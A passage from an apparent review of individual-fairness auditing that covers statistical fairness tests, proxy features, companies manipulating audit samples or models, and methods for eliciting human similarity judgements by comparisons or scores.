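where S is the average ratio, V its standard deviation and n the number of people. The factor 1.645 keeps the chance of failing a model that is actually within the limit to about 5% in large samples. If S is 1.5 and V is 2, a sample of 400 people gives 1.34 on the left and the model fails. With 100 people the same figures give 1.17 and it passes.

They applied the test to models that predict income from the Adult data. The models did not take race or sex as inputs, so swapping those attributes could not have changed their scores. With the learned distance, an ordinary neural network reached 3.68 and failed the test in all ten repetitions. A model corrected for group fairness did worse, at 5.71. One trained for individual fairness averaged 1.02 and passed every time, but its accuracy, averaged over high and low earners, was 76.5%, compared with 81.7% for the ordinary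 network. Xue and colleagues had seen a similar conflict between group and individual fairness. When they reweighted the training data to even out the groups, the added error rose from 6 points to 15 because the new model gave a large weight to race.

The 5% applies only to false alarms. An unfair model can pass if the search stops too soon, so Maity and colleagues advise running it for as long as the auditor can. The guarantee also assumes that the similarity rule is correct. When they made the distance slightly wrong in a simulation, the test began to reject some models that were fair under the correct distance. Because both tests measure an average, a model can also pass while treating a few people very badly.

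### What these methods miss

Some features are correlated with a protected attribute and act as proxies for it. If the bank marks down everyone from Westside, and most people there belong to one ethnic group, changing the ethnicity in Ben's file will not change his score. Barach found this problem after correcting every decision that the swap had changed. Women's selection rate rose from 8% of men's to 45%. It was still far below four-fifths because the model also used education and working hours, which are correlated with sex. The swap can't show whether the remaining gap is discrimination or a legitimate difference.

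Names are only part of what identifies a job applicant. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, had five language models estimate salaries for male and female versions of 2,484 résumés. The versions differed in name, title, pronouns and descriptive words, such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. Every model gave the male versions higher estimates on average, by 1% to 2.8%. In a smaller experiment that separated the descriptive words from the other cues, the name, title and pronouns explained between a third and three-fifths of the gap wherever they had a detectable effect. The descriptive words explained the rest, which an audit that changed only the names would have missed. Deleting the names may not be enough either. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) notes that earlier research found that the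 prose of anonymised résumés still reveals demographic identity.

An auditor can change more features at once to catch such proxies, but she may invent people who could not exist. If Ben has been working for 35 years, his 45-year-old copy would have started work at ten. Gradient searches have the same weakness. *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* uses a related method to alter records and warns that it can produce ages such as −1. Moving each feature to the nearest value in the real data removes impossible ages but not impossible combinations. A bank could reasonably object that its policy's score for an impossible person is not evidence of how it treats customers.

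Whatever the technique, a person has to settle some questions of similarity, such as whether "decisive" and "empathetic" describe equally good managers. If the rule for similarity doesn't cover a pair of cases, the software reports nothing, which is easy to mistake for a finding that there is no violation.

### How a company can mislead the audit

All of this assumes that the auditor has honest data and the real policy. *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* simulates a company that doctors its sample. In the company's full Adult data, one group's approval rate was 30% of the other's. The company altered the mix of records and drew samples until one looked good. It could then submit a tenth of the data, with a ratio of 54%, and still pass seven statistical tests of whether the sample was representative. On another dataset, it could raise the ratio from 67% to 95%, above the four-fifths threshold.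 Larger samples made this harder, and with a fifth of the Adult data the company could raise the ratio only to 42%. The obvious remedy is for the auditor to draw the sample.

A company can also switch models after the audit. Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, assume that the new model must repeat the old one's decisions on the cases the auditor checked but may do anything elsewhere. They prove that the company can then widen the gap between two groups' approval rates by at least

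(N − B)/s,

where N is the number of people whose decisions the company would want to reverse, B is the number of cases the auditor can check, and s is the size of the larger group. Suppose 500 people apply from Eastside and 500 from Westside, and the audited model approves 60% of each. To favour Eastside as much as possible, the company would approve the 200 people it had refused there and refuse the 300 it had approved in Westside, so N is 500. If the auditor checked 100 of these people, 400 reversals remain, and the gap can grow from nothing to 80 percentage points. This is a worst case, in which the company can deploy any rule it likes. In experiments with ordinary models, Verma and colleagues found smaller increases, but a larger audit still did not eliminate them.

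Both results, from 2025 and 2026, concern group measures. Neither study measured how far a company could manipulate an audit for individual fairness, so the percentages and the formula do not apply there, but the same two methods also work against such an audit. A doctored sample can leave out one person from an unfair pair. If the company switches models after the auditor's checks, a pair's scores are protected from changes only if she checked both people. If she checked a tenth of the applicants, the company can still change at least one score in about 99% of pairs.

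Attribute swaps also create people who never applied for a loan, such as the 45-year-old Ben, so the auditor has no past decisions to check their scores against. Unless she can query the live system, she has to trust the bank's claim that the model she tested is the one it uses.

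## How are judgements of similarity gathered and turned into a standard?

A thousand applicants form 499,500 pairs, so instead of asking people for the distance between every pair, researchers build a standard of similarity by asking easier questions and calculating the rest. Ilvento asks mostly for comparisons, such as whether Rosa is more like Carla or more like Dan, and adds a few numerical distances. Olson and colleagues use only comparisons and allow for wrong answers. Jung, Kearns and colleagues (2020), in *An Algorithmic Framework for Fairness Elicitation*, ask whether a policy should treat one person at least as well as another, then train the policy to follow the answers without using a distance.

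### Measuring from a reference person

Ilvento's method starts from a reference person, say an applicant called Rosa. Once a judge has placed everyone else at some distance from Rosa, the software can estimate the distance between any two of them. If Carla is 0.7 from Rosa and Dan is 0.3 from her, the estimate for Carla and Dan is the difference, 0.4. With r for the reference person, the estimate for x and y is

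|D(r, x) − D(r, y)|.

This never overstates the distance if the judge's distances obey the triangle inequality. Going from Rosa to Carla through Dan can't be shorter than going directly, so 0.7 ≤ 0.3 + D(Dan, Carla), and Carla and Dan must be at least 0.4 apart. They may be as far apart as 0.7 + 0.3 = 1.

A distance estimate that is too low is safe for training a policy. If the policy keeps Carla's and Dan's scores within 0.4 of each other, it also satisfies a judge who thinks the two are 0.6 apart. The bank may lose some accuracy because the policy separates them less than the judge would allow.

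Low estimates can do more harm in an audit. Suppose two applicants are both 0.5 from Rosa, one because of a low income and the other because of missed payments. The estimated distance between them is 0. With a slack of 0.1, the software would report a violation if their scores were 0.7 and 0.4, although the judge might consider the two applicants very different and see nothing wrong. Someone would have to show her the pair before accusing the bank.

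The guarantee also fails if the judge's distances break the triangle inequality, as Bechavod, Jung and Wu warned they might. For example, an auditor might put Ana 0.1 from Ben and 0.5 from Carla, but Ben and Carla only 0.1 apart. With Ana as the reference person, the estimated distance between Ben and Carla is 0.4, four times the auditor's figure, so the bank could treat them far more differently than the auditor would accept.

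### Replacing numbers with comparisons

Asking for every applicant's distance from Rosa would take about a thousand numerical answers, which Ilvento considers too many for a person to keep consistent. Her algorithm needs far fewer:

1. The judge puts the applicants in order of closeness to Rosa. To place a new applicant, the software asks whether Rosa is more like the new applicant or more like the person in the middle of the list so far. The answer rules out half the list, and the software repeats the question with the middle of the other half until it finds the right place.
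2. The judge gives the distance from Rosa to the first and the last person on the finished list.
3. If these two distances differ by no more than a chosen margin, the software gives everyone on the list the smaller one. Otherwise it cuts the list in half and goes back to step 2 for each half.

The software rounds each distance from Rosa down by at most the margin. If the margin is 0.1, the estimated distance between two applicants can therefore be too high by at most 0.1. Subtracting 0.1 from every estimate, and replacing negative results with 0, ensures that no estimate is too high.

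Ordering N people takes on the order of N log N comparisons. For 1,000 applicants, the software needs at most ten questions to place each one, or about 9,000 in total. Ilvento estimates the number of distances to be on the order of max(1/alpha, log N), where alpha is the margin, not the slack in the definition of a violation. With a margin of 0.1 and 1,000 people, both terms are about 10.

That formula leaves out constant factors, and its proof treats 1/alpha as a fixed number, so the true count can be several times higher. If the applicants' distances from Rosa are spread evenly, the judge gives about 30 numbers. The worst case is closer to 1/alpha multiplied by log N. If the applicants form ten tight clusters, each a little over 0.1 further from Rosa than the last, the software has to search for each boundary separately, and the judge gives more than 100 numbers, which is still far fewer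 than a thousand.

A judge who may answer "too close to call" has less to do. If she can't notice differences below 0.05, the applicants fall into at most about 20 groups around Rosa, so about 20 numerical answers are enough for any number of applicants. But the final estimates are less accurate. If her numbers may be off by up to 0.05, the estimates can be off by four times as much, or 0.2, which is twice the distance between Ana and Ben.

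### Using several reference people

Comparing people with Rosa alone can't distinguish two who differ from her equally but in different ways. Comparing them with a second reference person, Sam, may distinguish them. If the estimated difference between the two is 0 using Rosa and 0.3 using Sam, the software keeps 0.3. Neither estimate can be too high, so the larger one is closer to the truth.

Ilvento avoids asking for a new set of distances for each reference person by adding comparisons between two pairs, such as "Is Carla closer to Rosa than Dan is to Sam?" The software uses the answers to merge the separate lists into one, which it then halves as before. The number of distances it requests grows only with the logarithm of the number of reference people.

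The number of comparisons grows much faster. An estimate of the distance between two people falls short by at most twice the distance from the reference person to the nearer of the two, so nearly everyone needs a reference person close by. Ilvento suggests choosing reference people at random and gives a formula for how many. In one of her illustrations, 31% of people each have at least 4% of the population within a distance of 0.1. Her formula then requires about 155 reference people for a 95% chance that estimates fall short by no more than 0.6, and only for pairs that include someone from that 31%. For 1,000 applicants, 155 lists would take about 1.4 million comparisons, nearly three times the number of pairs. Ilvento calls her bounds conservative, and a real judge may need far fewer reference people, but the method saves work only if a few are enough.

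People who compare college applications can't hold every grade and essay in mind, and Ilvento suspects that they reduce each file to a couple of qualities, such as talent and work ethic. If a judge's distance were straight-line distance on a map with those two axes, an applicant's distances from three well-placed reference people would fix the applicant's position, much as distances from satellites fix the position of a phone.

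With too few reference people, the result can contradict the judge. She may consider Ana much more like Ben than like Carla, but if Ana and Carla are equally far from Rosa, their estimated distance is 0 and Carla looks like the closer match. Individual fairness permits this because the estimate is still not too high. But Ilvento gives an example of why it may be unacceptable. Most people would consider a tax system unfair if it charged the richest and the poorest the same rate and the middle class a different one.

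The method so far covers only people whom the judge has placed in order. To extend it to new applicants, Ilvento assumes that an algorithm can learn to answer yes-or-no questions such as "Is this person within 0.3 of Rosa?" The software runs this test at several cutoffs and picks the distance that fits most of the answers. If the judges agree with one another but no algorithm can learn to imitate them, she sees that as a possible reason to leave the decisions to people.

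### Learning from comparisons alone

Olson and colleagues drop the numerical questions and the requirement that every comparison be right, but they assume much more about the form of the distance and the pattern of the mistakes.

They assume a *Mahalanobis distance*, which measures how far apart two people are by weighting the differences between their recorded features:

d(x, y) = √[(x − y)ᵀ K (x − y)].

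Here x and y are the two people's lists of features, and K is a square table of weights. In the simplest case, each feature has one weight, on the diagonal of K, and the other entries are zero. The formula then squares each difference, multiplies it by the weight, adds up the results and takes the square root. Suppose income, in units of $10,000, has a weight of 0.04 and missed payments have a weight of 0.25. If Ben earns $5,000 less than Ana and has missed the same number of payments, the distance between them is √(0.04 × 0.5²) = 0.1. If Carla earns $20,000 less than Ana and has missed one more payment, the distance between Carla and Ana is √(0.04 × 2² + 0.25 × 1²) = √0.41, or about 0.64. When the other entries of K are not zero, they link features, so that a higher income and a higher debt, for example, can partly cancel.

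Olson and colleagues also assume that K has low rank, meaning the judge relies on only a few combinations of features. This assumption resembles Ilvento's guess about talent and work ethic.

A Mahalanobis distance must obey the triangle inequality. It also has to count an extra $10,000 of income the same for someone who earns $20,000 as for someone who earns $200,000, unless the bank first rescales income. It can't reflect anything that is missing from the file.

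For the mistakes, Olson and colleagues use the *Bradley-Terry model*, which statisticians introduced in 1952 for ranking things from paired comparisons. When a judge decides whether Ana is more like Ben or more like Carla, the model gives the probability of "Ben" as

exp(d²(Ana, Carla)) / [exp(d²(Ana, Ben)) + exp(d²(Ana, Carla))].

If the squared distance from Ana is 0.01 for Ben and 0.41 for Carla, the judge answers "Ben" about 60% of the time. If Ben and Carla were equally far from Ana, the judge would choose each half the time.

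### Where the scale comes from

Software cannot work out how large the distances are from comparisons that contain no mistakes. Doubling every distance would change none of the answers, since Ana would still be closer to Ben than to Carla. In the Bradley-Terry model, software can estimate the scale from how often mistakes occur. Doubling the distances raises the probability of the answer "Ben" from 60% to 83%, so the software will infer distances twice as large when 83% of the answers are "Ben" as when 60% are.

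Suppose two loan officers have the same opinion of every pair, but one makes fewer mistakes. Under the model, fewer mistakes imply that she sees bigger differences between people, so her estimated distances are larger. The bank can then treat similar applicants more differently under her standard than under her colleague's. If a judge never makes a mistake, no finite distances fit best.

The model is also poorly suited to distances capped at 1. Even if Ben were identical to Ana and Carla were at distance 1 from her, the model implies a 27% chance that the judge picks Carla. Olson and colleagues let distances exceed 1, and their definition of fairness includes a multiplier that sets how large a score gap each unit of distance permits. Somebody has to choose that multiplier, because comparisons do not provide it.

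### Finding the weights

The natural way to estimate K is to find the weights that make the observed answers most probable. Gradient descent does this by changing the weights in small steps, each in the direction that improves the fit fastest. From a bad starting point it may get stuck or move very slowly, so Olson and colleagues first calculate a good one.

For each person, say Ana, the software collects all the answers about who is more like her. It then sets up a random walk among the other people that tends to move towards whoever the judge considered less like Ana. The share of time the walk spends on each person gives that person's squared distance from Ana, up to an unknown constant. After doing this for everyone, the software removes the constants and finds the table of weights that best fits the distances. This stage is called *spectral* because it uses eigenvectors, the directions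 that a table of numbers only stretches or shrinks. Gradient descent then refines the weights.

Olson and colleagues prove that, after T steps with n people, the error in K is at most a constant times

e^(−T) + 1/n.

The first term soon vanishes, so the remaining error bound depends on the number of people, n. Doubling n halves the bound but requires about eight times as many answers, because the proof assumes that the judge answers a fixed share of all possible comparisons, and their number grows with the cube of n.

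In their synthetic experiments, Olson and colleagues used 120 invented people with 20 features each and included each possible comparison with a probability of one half, which gave about 840,000 answers. A person who answered one every ten seconds would need more than 2,300 hours. A computer generated the answers instead, using the Bradley-Terry model and a randomly chosen "true" distance. They did the same with five real datasets, on subjects including employment, credit-card default and diabetes. The estimates approached the true distance quickly, as they should when the data follow the model exactly.

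They then trained neural networks to be fair according to the estimated distance and measured the networks' fairness by both the estimated and the true distance. The average loss ratio of Maity, Xue and colleagues differed between the two distances by less than 1% in 13 of 14 settings and by 6.2% in the other. Nearly all the ratios were close to 1, but a network that gave everyone almost the same score would also produce such a ratio, whatever the distance. The agreement is therefore weak evidence that the estimate was good.

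A stricter measure takes the pair with the largest score gap per unit of distance, which is closer to what individual fairness requires. On this measure, the results from the estimated and true distances differed by between 1% and 160%. On one synthetic dataset the worst ratio was 13.6 by the estimated distance and 26.1 by the true one, so the estimate understated it by almost half. On the credit-card data the estimate overstated the ratio, giving 2.5 when the true value was 0.9. Olson and colleagues regard this measure as unstable, because a tiny error in a very small distance can change it greatly. That is a fair criticism of the statistic, but individual fairness is mainly meant to protect pairs at very small distances.

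### Constraints without a distance

Jung and colleagues, like Gillen and colleagues, rely on people to recognise unfairness that they may not be able to define. They propose showing a judge two people and offering four answers:

- The policy should treat Ana and Ben alike.
- It should treat Ana at least as well as Ben.
- It should treat Ben at least as well as Ana.
- It may treat them differently in either direction.

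None of these specifies whether Ana should get the loan. Jung and colleagues leave that to the learning algorithm, because they take fairness to concern equal treatment rather than correct treatment. They cite the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser, who reportedly said that the police had treated him unjustly by hitting him without provocation, but not unfairly, because they did the same to everyone else.

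If the judge wants Ben treated at least as well as Ana, the policy must satisfy

score(Ana) − score(Ben) ≤ γ,

where γ (gamma) is a small allowance. This is the usual test for a violation with a distance of 0 and γ as the slack. "Alike" adds the same requirement in the other direction, and the fourth answer adds nothing, which amounts to a distance of 1. The method therefore knows only the two extreme distances, but it can express a one-way demand, which a distance cannot.

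The demands can be harsh when there is nothing between the extremes. Suppose the judge wants Ana treated like Ben, Ben like Carla, and Carla like Dan. If γ is 0, all four must get the same score, even if the judge sees a clear difference between Ana and Dan. With a distance, the small differences along the chain could add up, so Ana and Dan could get different scores.

Satisfying the judges' answers may be impossible without a large loss of accuracy, so Jung and colleagues add another allowance, η (eta). It caps the average amount by which pairs exceed γ, with each pair weighted by the share of judges who asked for the constraint. With γ at 0.1, Ana's score of 0.8 and Ben's of 0.4 differ by 0.3 more than the limit. If three out of five judges asked for this constraint, the excess counts as 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18. If the judges considered 20 constraints and no other pair exceeds γ, the average is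 0.18 / 20 = 0.009, so an η of 0.01 would let the policy pass with Ana's and Ben's scores unchanged.

The algorithm searches for the most accurate policy under these constraints by running a game between two players. The first player proposes a policy that minimises errors plus penalties for breaking constraints, and the second then raises the penalties on the constraints that the policy breaks. After many rounds, the average of the proposed policies is close to the best possible.

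Jung and colleagues prove how close their method comes to the best policy, assuming that an ordinary learning method can always find the best policy for given penalties. Their formula requires about 160 million rounds for 1,000 people to guarantee an error rate within 2 percentage points of the best and constraints broken by at most an extra 0.05, but 1,000 rounds were enough in their experiments. They also prove that, with enough people and enough pairs, the average excess among new people will be close to the average in the training data. Like Rothblum and Yona's guarantee, this covers the average and not every pair.

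### What 43 students asked for

This is the only one of the three methods that has been tried with human judges. Jung and colleagues recruited 43 undergraduates and showed each 50 random pairs of defendants from the COMPAS records. The students saw each defendant's age, sex, race, criminal record and current charge, but not whether the defendant had reoffended. The researchers gave no guidance on what fairness meant, so a student who thought that the police watch minorities more closely could give less weight to a Black defendant's record.

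The students said only whether the policy should treat the two defendants equally. They could not choose from the four answers, so the one-way demands remain untested. Together they produced 1,432 constraints, about 33 each.

Jung and colleagues trained a separate policy for each student to predict reoffending. Without fairness constraints, the best policy was wrong about 32% of the time. When they applied each student's constraints, the loss of accuracy depended heavily on the student. For some students, a small loss of accuracy brought a large gain in fairness. For others, the best option was to mix the unconstrained policy with random guesses, and the error rose to 50% when the constraints were fully enforced.

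The more constraints a student asked for, the less accurate the resulting policy tended to be. With γ at 0.3, the correlation between the number of constraints and the error was 0.69. The choice of pairs evidently mattered too, since error differed by almost 8 percentage points among students with about 16 constraints each. No policy can be right about both a defendant who reoffended and one who did not while treating them equally, but the number of constraints linking such pairs predicted error less well than the total number did, with a correlation of 0.49.

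Jung and colleagues also pooled all 1,432 constraints. The policy could return to the unconstrained error of 32% if it was allowed to break the constraints by about 25% on average. They conclude that roughly a quarter of the constraints caused all the difficulty. That follows if the policy makes yes-or-no predictions, because it then breaks each constraint either completely or not at all. Otherwise, a gap of 0.25 on every pair could produce the same average, and the difficulty would not come from a small group of constraints.

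These results come from the same records that the researchers used for training, and students are not defendants, as Jung and colleagues point out. The students also constrained fewer than one in 10,000 of the nearly 17 million pairs that the 5,829 defendants form. These constraints affected everyone else only because the policy was a simple formula, which can't change one defendant's score without changing many others'.

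### What each method asks of the judge

| | Ilvento | Olson and colleagues | Jung and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Who is more like the reference person, plus some distances | Who is more like a given person | How the policy should treat one person relative to another |
| Answers needed | About 9,000 comparisons and 30 to 120 distances for 1,000 people and one reference person | About 840,000 for 120 people in the synthetic experiments | 50 per student in the study; more for the guarantee about new people |
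| Assumptions about the judge | Consistent answers and distances that obey the triangle inequality | A Mahalanobis distance, and mistakes that follow the Bradley-Terry model | None about consistency |
| Evidence | Mathematical proof | Proof and simulated answers | Proof and 43 students |

Judges also answer different kinds of questions. In a similarity question, the judge says how much two borrowers have in common, and the rule of individual fairness is then used to turn her answer into limits on their scores. Jung and colleagues instead ask directly how the policy should treat two people. A judge may find two defendants quite different and still want the policy to treat them alike, for example because she blames the difference on policing. She can say so when asked about treatment, but to express the same view in a similarity question, she has to understand that "similar" means "deserving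 similar treatment".

In return, a distance is easier to reuse. Once a regulator has one, software can apply it to any bank's policy and to applicants whom no judge has seen. The students' constraints can test another policy only on the pairs they judged. If Ana and Ben were not one of those pairs, somebody would have to ask a judge to compare them.

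## Do numbers or comparisons serve an audit better?

An accurate number gives a bank more information than a comparison does. If an auditor says that Ana and Ben are 0.1 apart, the bank can check whether their scores are close enough. If she says only that Ana is more like Ben than like Carla, the bank can't tell whether a score gap of 0.4 is too large.

Comparisons are easier to give and to combine than numbers. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022) notes that people who pick the odd one out of three images don't have to share a numerical scale, or even be aware of how similar the images seem to them. Ratings can be cheaper to collect, but *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (2026) warns that even a thumbs-up can mean different things to different people. Ilvento's method uses many comparisons and a few numbers. How many numbers an audit needs depends on how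 much more reliable comparisons are, and on whether there is another way to measure the size of the differences.

### Seven tasks in both formats

Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) tested the two formats in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* They gave each of seven tasks to 100 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs. They randomly assigned people either to give a number for every item or to see the items in pairs and pick the one with the larger number. To measure error the same way in both formats, the researchers turned the numbers into comparisons by checking which of two consecutive answers was larger, and counted a tie as half an error. For the two tasks without correct answers, "error" is how often people disagreed with one another.

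Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015) revised several of the figures in a later version, *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*:

| Task | Error, comparing | Error, scoring | Median time, comparing | Median time, scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% | 17% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 20% | 84 s | 144 s |
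| Spelling mistakes in a text | 40% | 42% | 316 s | 525 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 29% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Quality of advertising taglines (disagreement) | 44% | 42% | 251 s | 342 s |
| Relevance of search results (disagreement) | 31% | 35% | 105 s | 185 s |

Comparing was clearly better than scoring for circles and piano notes. The other differences are 4 percentage points or less, and scoring was slightly better for taglines. The revision matters most for city distances, where the 2014 paper reported a 46% error for scoring and the advantage of comparing is now only 3 points. This task is the closest to judging similarity, because people estimated how far apart two things were. None of the seven tasks asked about fairness.

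The times also make comparing look faster than it probably was. *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions* (Rastogi, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2020) reanalysed six of the tasks and counted 3,688 comparisons, including those converted from scores. Together the six tasks had 74 items, or 37 pairs, and each task had 100 people, so the count is about what one would expect if everyone saw each item only once. On that assumption, people who compared gave half as many answers as people who scored. A comparison of two city distances took about 10.5 seconds and a numerical estimate about 9, and comparing was slower per answer in four of the six tasks.

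Rastogi and colleagues found that direct comparisons follow a different pattern from comparisons converted from scores (p = 0.003). People apparently don't compare two things by scoring each and subtracting. An auditor's comparisons may therefore conflict with her own scores, and this test cannot show which to believe.

### When comparing beats scoring

Even if comparisons contain fewer errors, each one reveals only which of two things is larger. Shah and colleagues worked out how these effects balance in a simple statistical model. Suppose judges give n answers about d items, and each score is the true value plus a random error with standard deviation σ_c. Each item gets n/d scores, and averaging them leaves an expected squared error per item of

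σ_c² · d/n.

In a comparison, a random error with standard deviation σ_o shifts the difference between the two items before the judge picks the larger. With enough answers, spread evenly over all the pairs, the best method has a worst-case squared error per item of

C · σ_o² · d/n,

where C does not depend on the number of answers or items. Both errors shrink at the same rate, so collecting more answers doesn't change which format is better. Comparing wins if C · σ_o² is less than σ_c².

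The theorem gives only a wide range for C. If the true values lie between −1 and 1 and σ_o is 1, C could be anything from about 0.00002 to 10,000. Comparing is then certain to be better only if σ_c is above 100, an implausibly large error on a scale two units long, and scoring is certain to be better only if σ_c is below about 0.004. Any realistic case lies in between, where the theorem doesn't show which method is better.

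Shah and colleagues therefore advise trying both formats on a few questions with known answers. A bank cannot do this for fairness, because nobody knows the correct answer for how alike Ana and Ben are. It could instead check how often judges agree, but they may agree because they share a prejudice.

The researchers also combined the answers of five randomly chosen people from each group and compared the results with the true values. For city distances, the squared error was 0.168 with comparisons and 0.330 with scores. For spelling mistakes, scores did slightly better, with an error of 0.350 against 0.358 for comparisons. In the 2014 paper, however, the researchers first rescaled every set of estimates to run from −1 to 1, like the true values. This gave the comparisons a scale, which they lack in an audit.

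The result for city distances may also be out of date. The combined scores had a rank correlation with the truth of only 0.085, which means they put about 54% of pairs in the right order. That fits the original error rate of 46% but is hard to reconcile with the revised rate of 20%, and the 2015 version repeats the correlation unchanged.

### Later experiments

Experienced professionals also seem to do better when they compare. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 51 practising lawyers judge legal documents that an AI model had written for 30 tasks. The researchers had asked the model for excellent, good and intermediate versions, so they knew the intended order. For each task, a lawyer either scored three versions against a detailed list of criteria or compared them in pairs. The comparisons favoured the version of higher intended quality 66.9% of the time, and the scores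 54.2%. The median comparison took 1.9 minutes, and the median scoring took 4.7.

The better versions also tended to be longer. Yang and colleagues had lawyers judge new pairs in which they had reversed which version was longer, and estimated that length accounted for about 66% of the comparisons' advantage over chance. If that share applied throughout, the comparisons would have been right about 56% of the time without the length cue, barely more often than the scores. The researchers point out that length may be part of quality in legal work. But an auditor who relied on an equally easy cue, such as an impressive job title, could make quick, consistent judgements that were unfair. The experiment also tested a long list of criteria rather than a single rating, which might have done better or worse.

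Results from smaller studies vary more on time than on reliability. Judges who compared agreed with one another more than judges who rated, both for computer-generated gestures in *To Rate or Not To Rate* (2021) and for image captions in *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026). The time per answer differed by only about six seconds between formats in the gesture study and did not differ significantly in the caption study. In *Efficient Story Point Estimation With Comparative Learning* (2025), software developers judging how much work a task needed were faster and more confident when they compared. A handful of people judging art in *Modeling Art Evaluations from Comparative Judgments* (2026) were also much faster when they compared, but only some of them were more accurate.

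An audit that uses comparisons can take longer even when each answer is faster, because ranking by comparison can require many more answers. In *Pairwise, Magnitude, or Stars*, Checco and Demartini (2016) asked 600 people to judge ten paintings in three ways: with one to five stars, with any positive whole number, and by comparing all 45 pairs. The participants then saw the three rankings without knowing which was which. Of those with a favourite, 243 chose the ranking from their comparisons, 107 the one from stars and 98 the one from free numbers. But the comparisons took the longest in total, and their ranking had the advantage of being based on 45 answers instead of 10.

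Comparisons require more reading than numerical estimates. An auditor reads two files to estimate the distance between two people, but three to say whether Ana is more like Ben or Carla.

### Learning from ratings of defendants

In *An Empirical Study on Learning Fairness Metrics for COMPAS Data*, Wang, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2019) argue that ratings are practical because organisations often have them already. A bank may have years of loan officers' assessments but no record of which applicants the officers considered alike.

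Wang and colleagues recruited 29 Americans who said they had served on a jury. They kept the 20 who passed the attention checks and took at least 45 minutes. Each participant read short descriptions of the same 200 defendants, rated on a five-point scale how likely each was to reoffend within two years, and said whether to grant bail.

The researchers then used three existing methods to learn Mahalanobis distances from the risk ratings. One method first turned the ratings into comparisons. If a participant gave three defendants risks of 2, 3 and 5, the method treated the first as more like the second than the third. The researchers learned the distances from 140 defendants and tested them on the other 60. The learned distances predicted ratings slightly better than straight-line distance between the recorded features and reproduced the comparisons significantly better.

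The method did less well on the COMPAS tool's own risk scores. The learned distance got between 29% and 39% of comparisons wrong, depending on the settings, while straight-line distance got 31% to 40% wrong. The differences were only 1 to 5 percentage points, with standard deviations of 3 to 6 points, although Wang and colleagues call this a large margin.

A more basic problem is that these distances measure similarity of predicted risk. Two defendants with the same rating count as alike even if the participant rated them for quite different reasons. A participant who believed that fairness requires ignoring a difference that predicts crime could not express this. Participants even earned a bonus for bail decisions that matched what the defendants later did, which rewarded good prediction.

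The bail decisions show that a rating doesn't determine a decision:

| Participant's rating of the risk | Lowest bail rate of any participant | Average bail rate | Highest bail rate of any participant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely unlikely to reoffend | 96.8% | 99.6% | 100% |
| Unlikely | 77.9% | 96.6% | 100% |
| Neither likely nor unlikely | 50.0% | 84.7% | 100% |
| Likely | 0% | 43.1% | 95.6% |
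| Extremely likely | 0% | 18.9% | 76.5% |

On average, participants granted bail to 18.9% of the defendants they rated extremely likely to reoffend, but individual rates ranged from 0% to 76.5%. Participants may have meant different things by "extremely likely" or accepted different levels of risk. The extreme rates may also come from people who rarely used that rating. In any case, two auditors can both call Ana and Ben "very similar" and still disagree about whether a gap of 0.4 is too large, so the bank has to ask them about the gap directly.

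### What an ordering leaves out

Comparisons can't reveal that disagreement, however many the bank collects. As *Ordinal Characterization of Similarity Judgments* (2023) explains, a distance is compatible with someone's comparisons if it puts the differences between things in the same order. Many distances can do that. Two auditors might have these:

| Pair | First auditor's distance | Second auditor's distance |
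|---|---|---|
| Ana and Ben | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| Ben and Carla | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Ana and Carla | 0.50 | 0.60 |

Both sets of distances obey the triangle inequality, and both auditors would answer every comparison the same way. But with a slack of 0.1, the first auditor would call the 0.4 gap between Ana's and Ben's scores a violation, while the second would accept it.

Software can estimate a scale from how often judges make mistakes, as Olson and colleagues do with the Bradley-Terry model. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) object that how often people make a choice is a poor guide to how much it matters. Nearly everyone would choose a text without an obvious spelling mistake over the same text with one, and accurate medical advice over dangerous advice. The model would therefore treat the two improvements as equally large.

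Whitfill and Slocum study how to choose between language models, not fairness. They prove that no method can always find the model a developer would most prefer using only the developer's choice between two responses to each question. In their example, one model corrects a dangerous medical error, which is worth 100 units, and the other answers two other questions slightly better, which is worth 0.2 units each. The second model wins two of the three comparisons, but the first is far better overall. A bank choosing between two policies could face a similar problem if one removed the gap of 0.4 between Ana and Ben and the other slightly reduced two harmless gaps.

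Whitfill and Slocum asked people how much they would pay for the better response. They collected more than 25,000 such judgements, and participants reported that naming an amount took only about 6–10% longer than choosing a response. A model trained on the amounts predicted new amounts with 56% less squared error than a model trained on choices, partly because it had been trained on the same kind of answer that the test measured.

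### How far similarity answers can go

A bank can sometimes make a reasonable correction without knowing exactly how large a score gap the auditor will allow. *Elicited Adaptation* (Shrey Shah, 2026) considers two kinds of answer. *Similarity answers* determine which pairs of people deserve protection, and *tolerance answers* determine how large a score gap a protected pair may have. The bank wants to satisfy the auditor while keeping the largest change to anyone's score as small as possible.

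Shah constructed a family of cases to show what each kind of answer contributes. One case has five applicants with scores of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. The auditor wants to protect two pairs of applicants, either the first with the second and the third with the fourth, or the second with the third and the fourth with the fifth. The bank doesn't know which two pairs, and it knows only that the tolerance is at most 0.125, half the gap between neighbouring scores.

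To find out which pairs to protect, the bank asks repeatedly about one pair from each set. The number of answers needed doesn't grow with the number of applicants, because the bank knows that all the pairs in a set would get the same answer. It then gives both people in each protected pair the score halfway between their old ones, which changes each score by 0.125. Changes of 0.1 would have been enough if the true tolerance is 0.05, and changes of 0.0625 at the highest possible tolerance, so the bank never changes scores by more than twice the necessary amount. Without similarity answers, it would have to protect all four neighbouring pairs, and the largest change at a tolerance of 0.05 would be 0.4.

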